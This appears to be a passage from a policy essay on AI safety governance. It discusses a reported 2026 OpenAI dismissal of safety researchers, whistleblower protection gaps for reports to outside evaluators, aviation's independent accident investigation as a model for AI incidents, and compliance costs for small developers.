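A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain an employee's position can be. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what they had shared.

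The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the group's open letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) also reports their view that the company punished them for being outspoken.

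Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. OpenAI's policy, its investigation report and the messages themselves would settle the question. METR should have its own copies of anything Korbak sent it, so OpenAI doesn't have sole control of all the evidence.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is accurate. The law protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR, an outside evaluator, is neither. Yet outside evaluators can do little unless employees talk to them frankly. Lawmakers could close this gap by also protecting reports to evaluators the developer has appointed, and by requiring those evaluators to protect genuine trade secrets.

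The researchers also wrote that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI acted properly. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may protect themselves by telling evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing its rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators, without revealing anything about the three people.

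Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a fair description of what the public can see, but governments have more power. The European Commission and California's attorney general had both demanded information from OpenAI.

### What aviation does differently

A company that investigates its own accident frankly may produce the best evidence against itself. Lawmakers could bar the report from being used in lawsuits, which would make candor safer but might deprive victims of proof. If they allow its use, the company might have lawyers write the report to limit its liability.

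Aviation avoids much of this conflict by having a separate body investigate accidents. Under international rules, accident investigations exist solely to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates but cannot fine anyone, and another agency regulates the industry. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts, but lawyers and representatives of people seeking compensation do not take part.

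Investigations are only partly separate from lawsuits. Federal law bars the use of the board's own report, including its conclusion about probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But factual reports by its investigators are generally admissible, and families can still obtain the airline's records through discovery. On international flights, an airline also owes compensation up to a fixed limit without proof of fault, so families depend less on finding a damaging admission.

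Even aviation's safety system needs someone to make the records. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. Boeing's procedures required workers to document the panel's removal at the factory, but the company could not find any such record. Investigators learned part of what had happened from a photograph that workers had attached to a text message. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. Congress then required recorders that keep 25 hours of sound.

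AI needs the independent investigator more than any other part of this design. The NTSB can choose its questions without the airline's agreement, whereas METR and Redwood Research accepted OpenAI's limits on their review of the Hugging Face attack. An equivalent body for AI could secure the logs within hours, interview staff and publish the sequence of events.

There are good reasons not to copy the whole aviation system. A plane crash is public, but a model can misbehave for months before anyone outside the laboratory knows, so an AI investigator would depend on broader reporting duties. Regulators also approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, while in most of the world nobody has judged a frontier model in this way. Lawsuits are one of the few external pressures on the model's developer, and it would be a mistake to give them up in return for candor.

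A narrower protection would be more sensible. Courts could exclude the investigator's conclusions, and employees' statements to the investigator, from lawsuits for damages, so an engineer could explain a mistake without supplying evidence for the plaintiff. Logs, test results and messages that existed before the investigation would remain available to plaintiffs, even if the company had given them to the investigator. The protection should not apply in cases of deliberate deception.

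### The cost to small developers

Documentation costs roughly the same whether a company is large or small, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. For example, if a training data summary took €15,000 of staff time, it would cost 1.5 percent of yearly revenue for a startup that earns €1 million, but 0.00015 percent for a company that earns €10 billion. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overburden small companies without changing what large ones do.

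The laws differ in how much they burden small developers. SB 53's thresholds exclude nearly all of them, but under AB 2013 a two-person company that substantially modifies someone else's model and offers it to Californians may have to document the same twelve items as OpenAI.

Small developers have nonetheless managed the European form well. Many of them train on public datasets and have less to hide. A large laboratory has enough staff to complete the form, but any specific detail it publishes may help a copyright owner or a competitor. Free templates would therefore help startups much more than they would improve large laboratories' answers.
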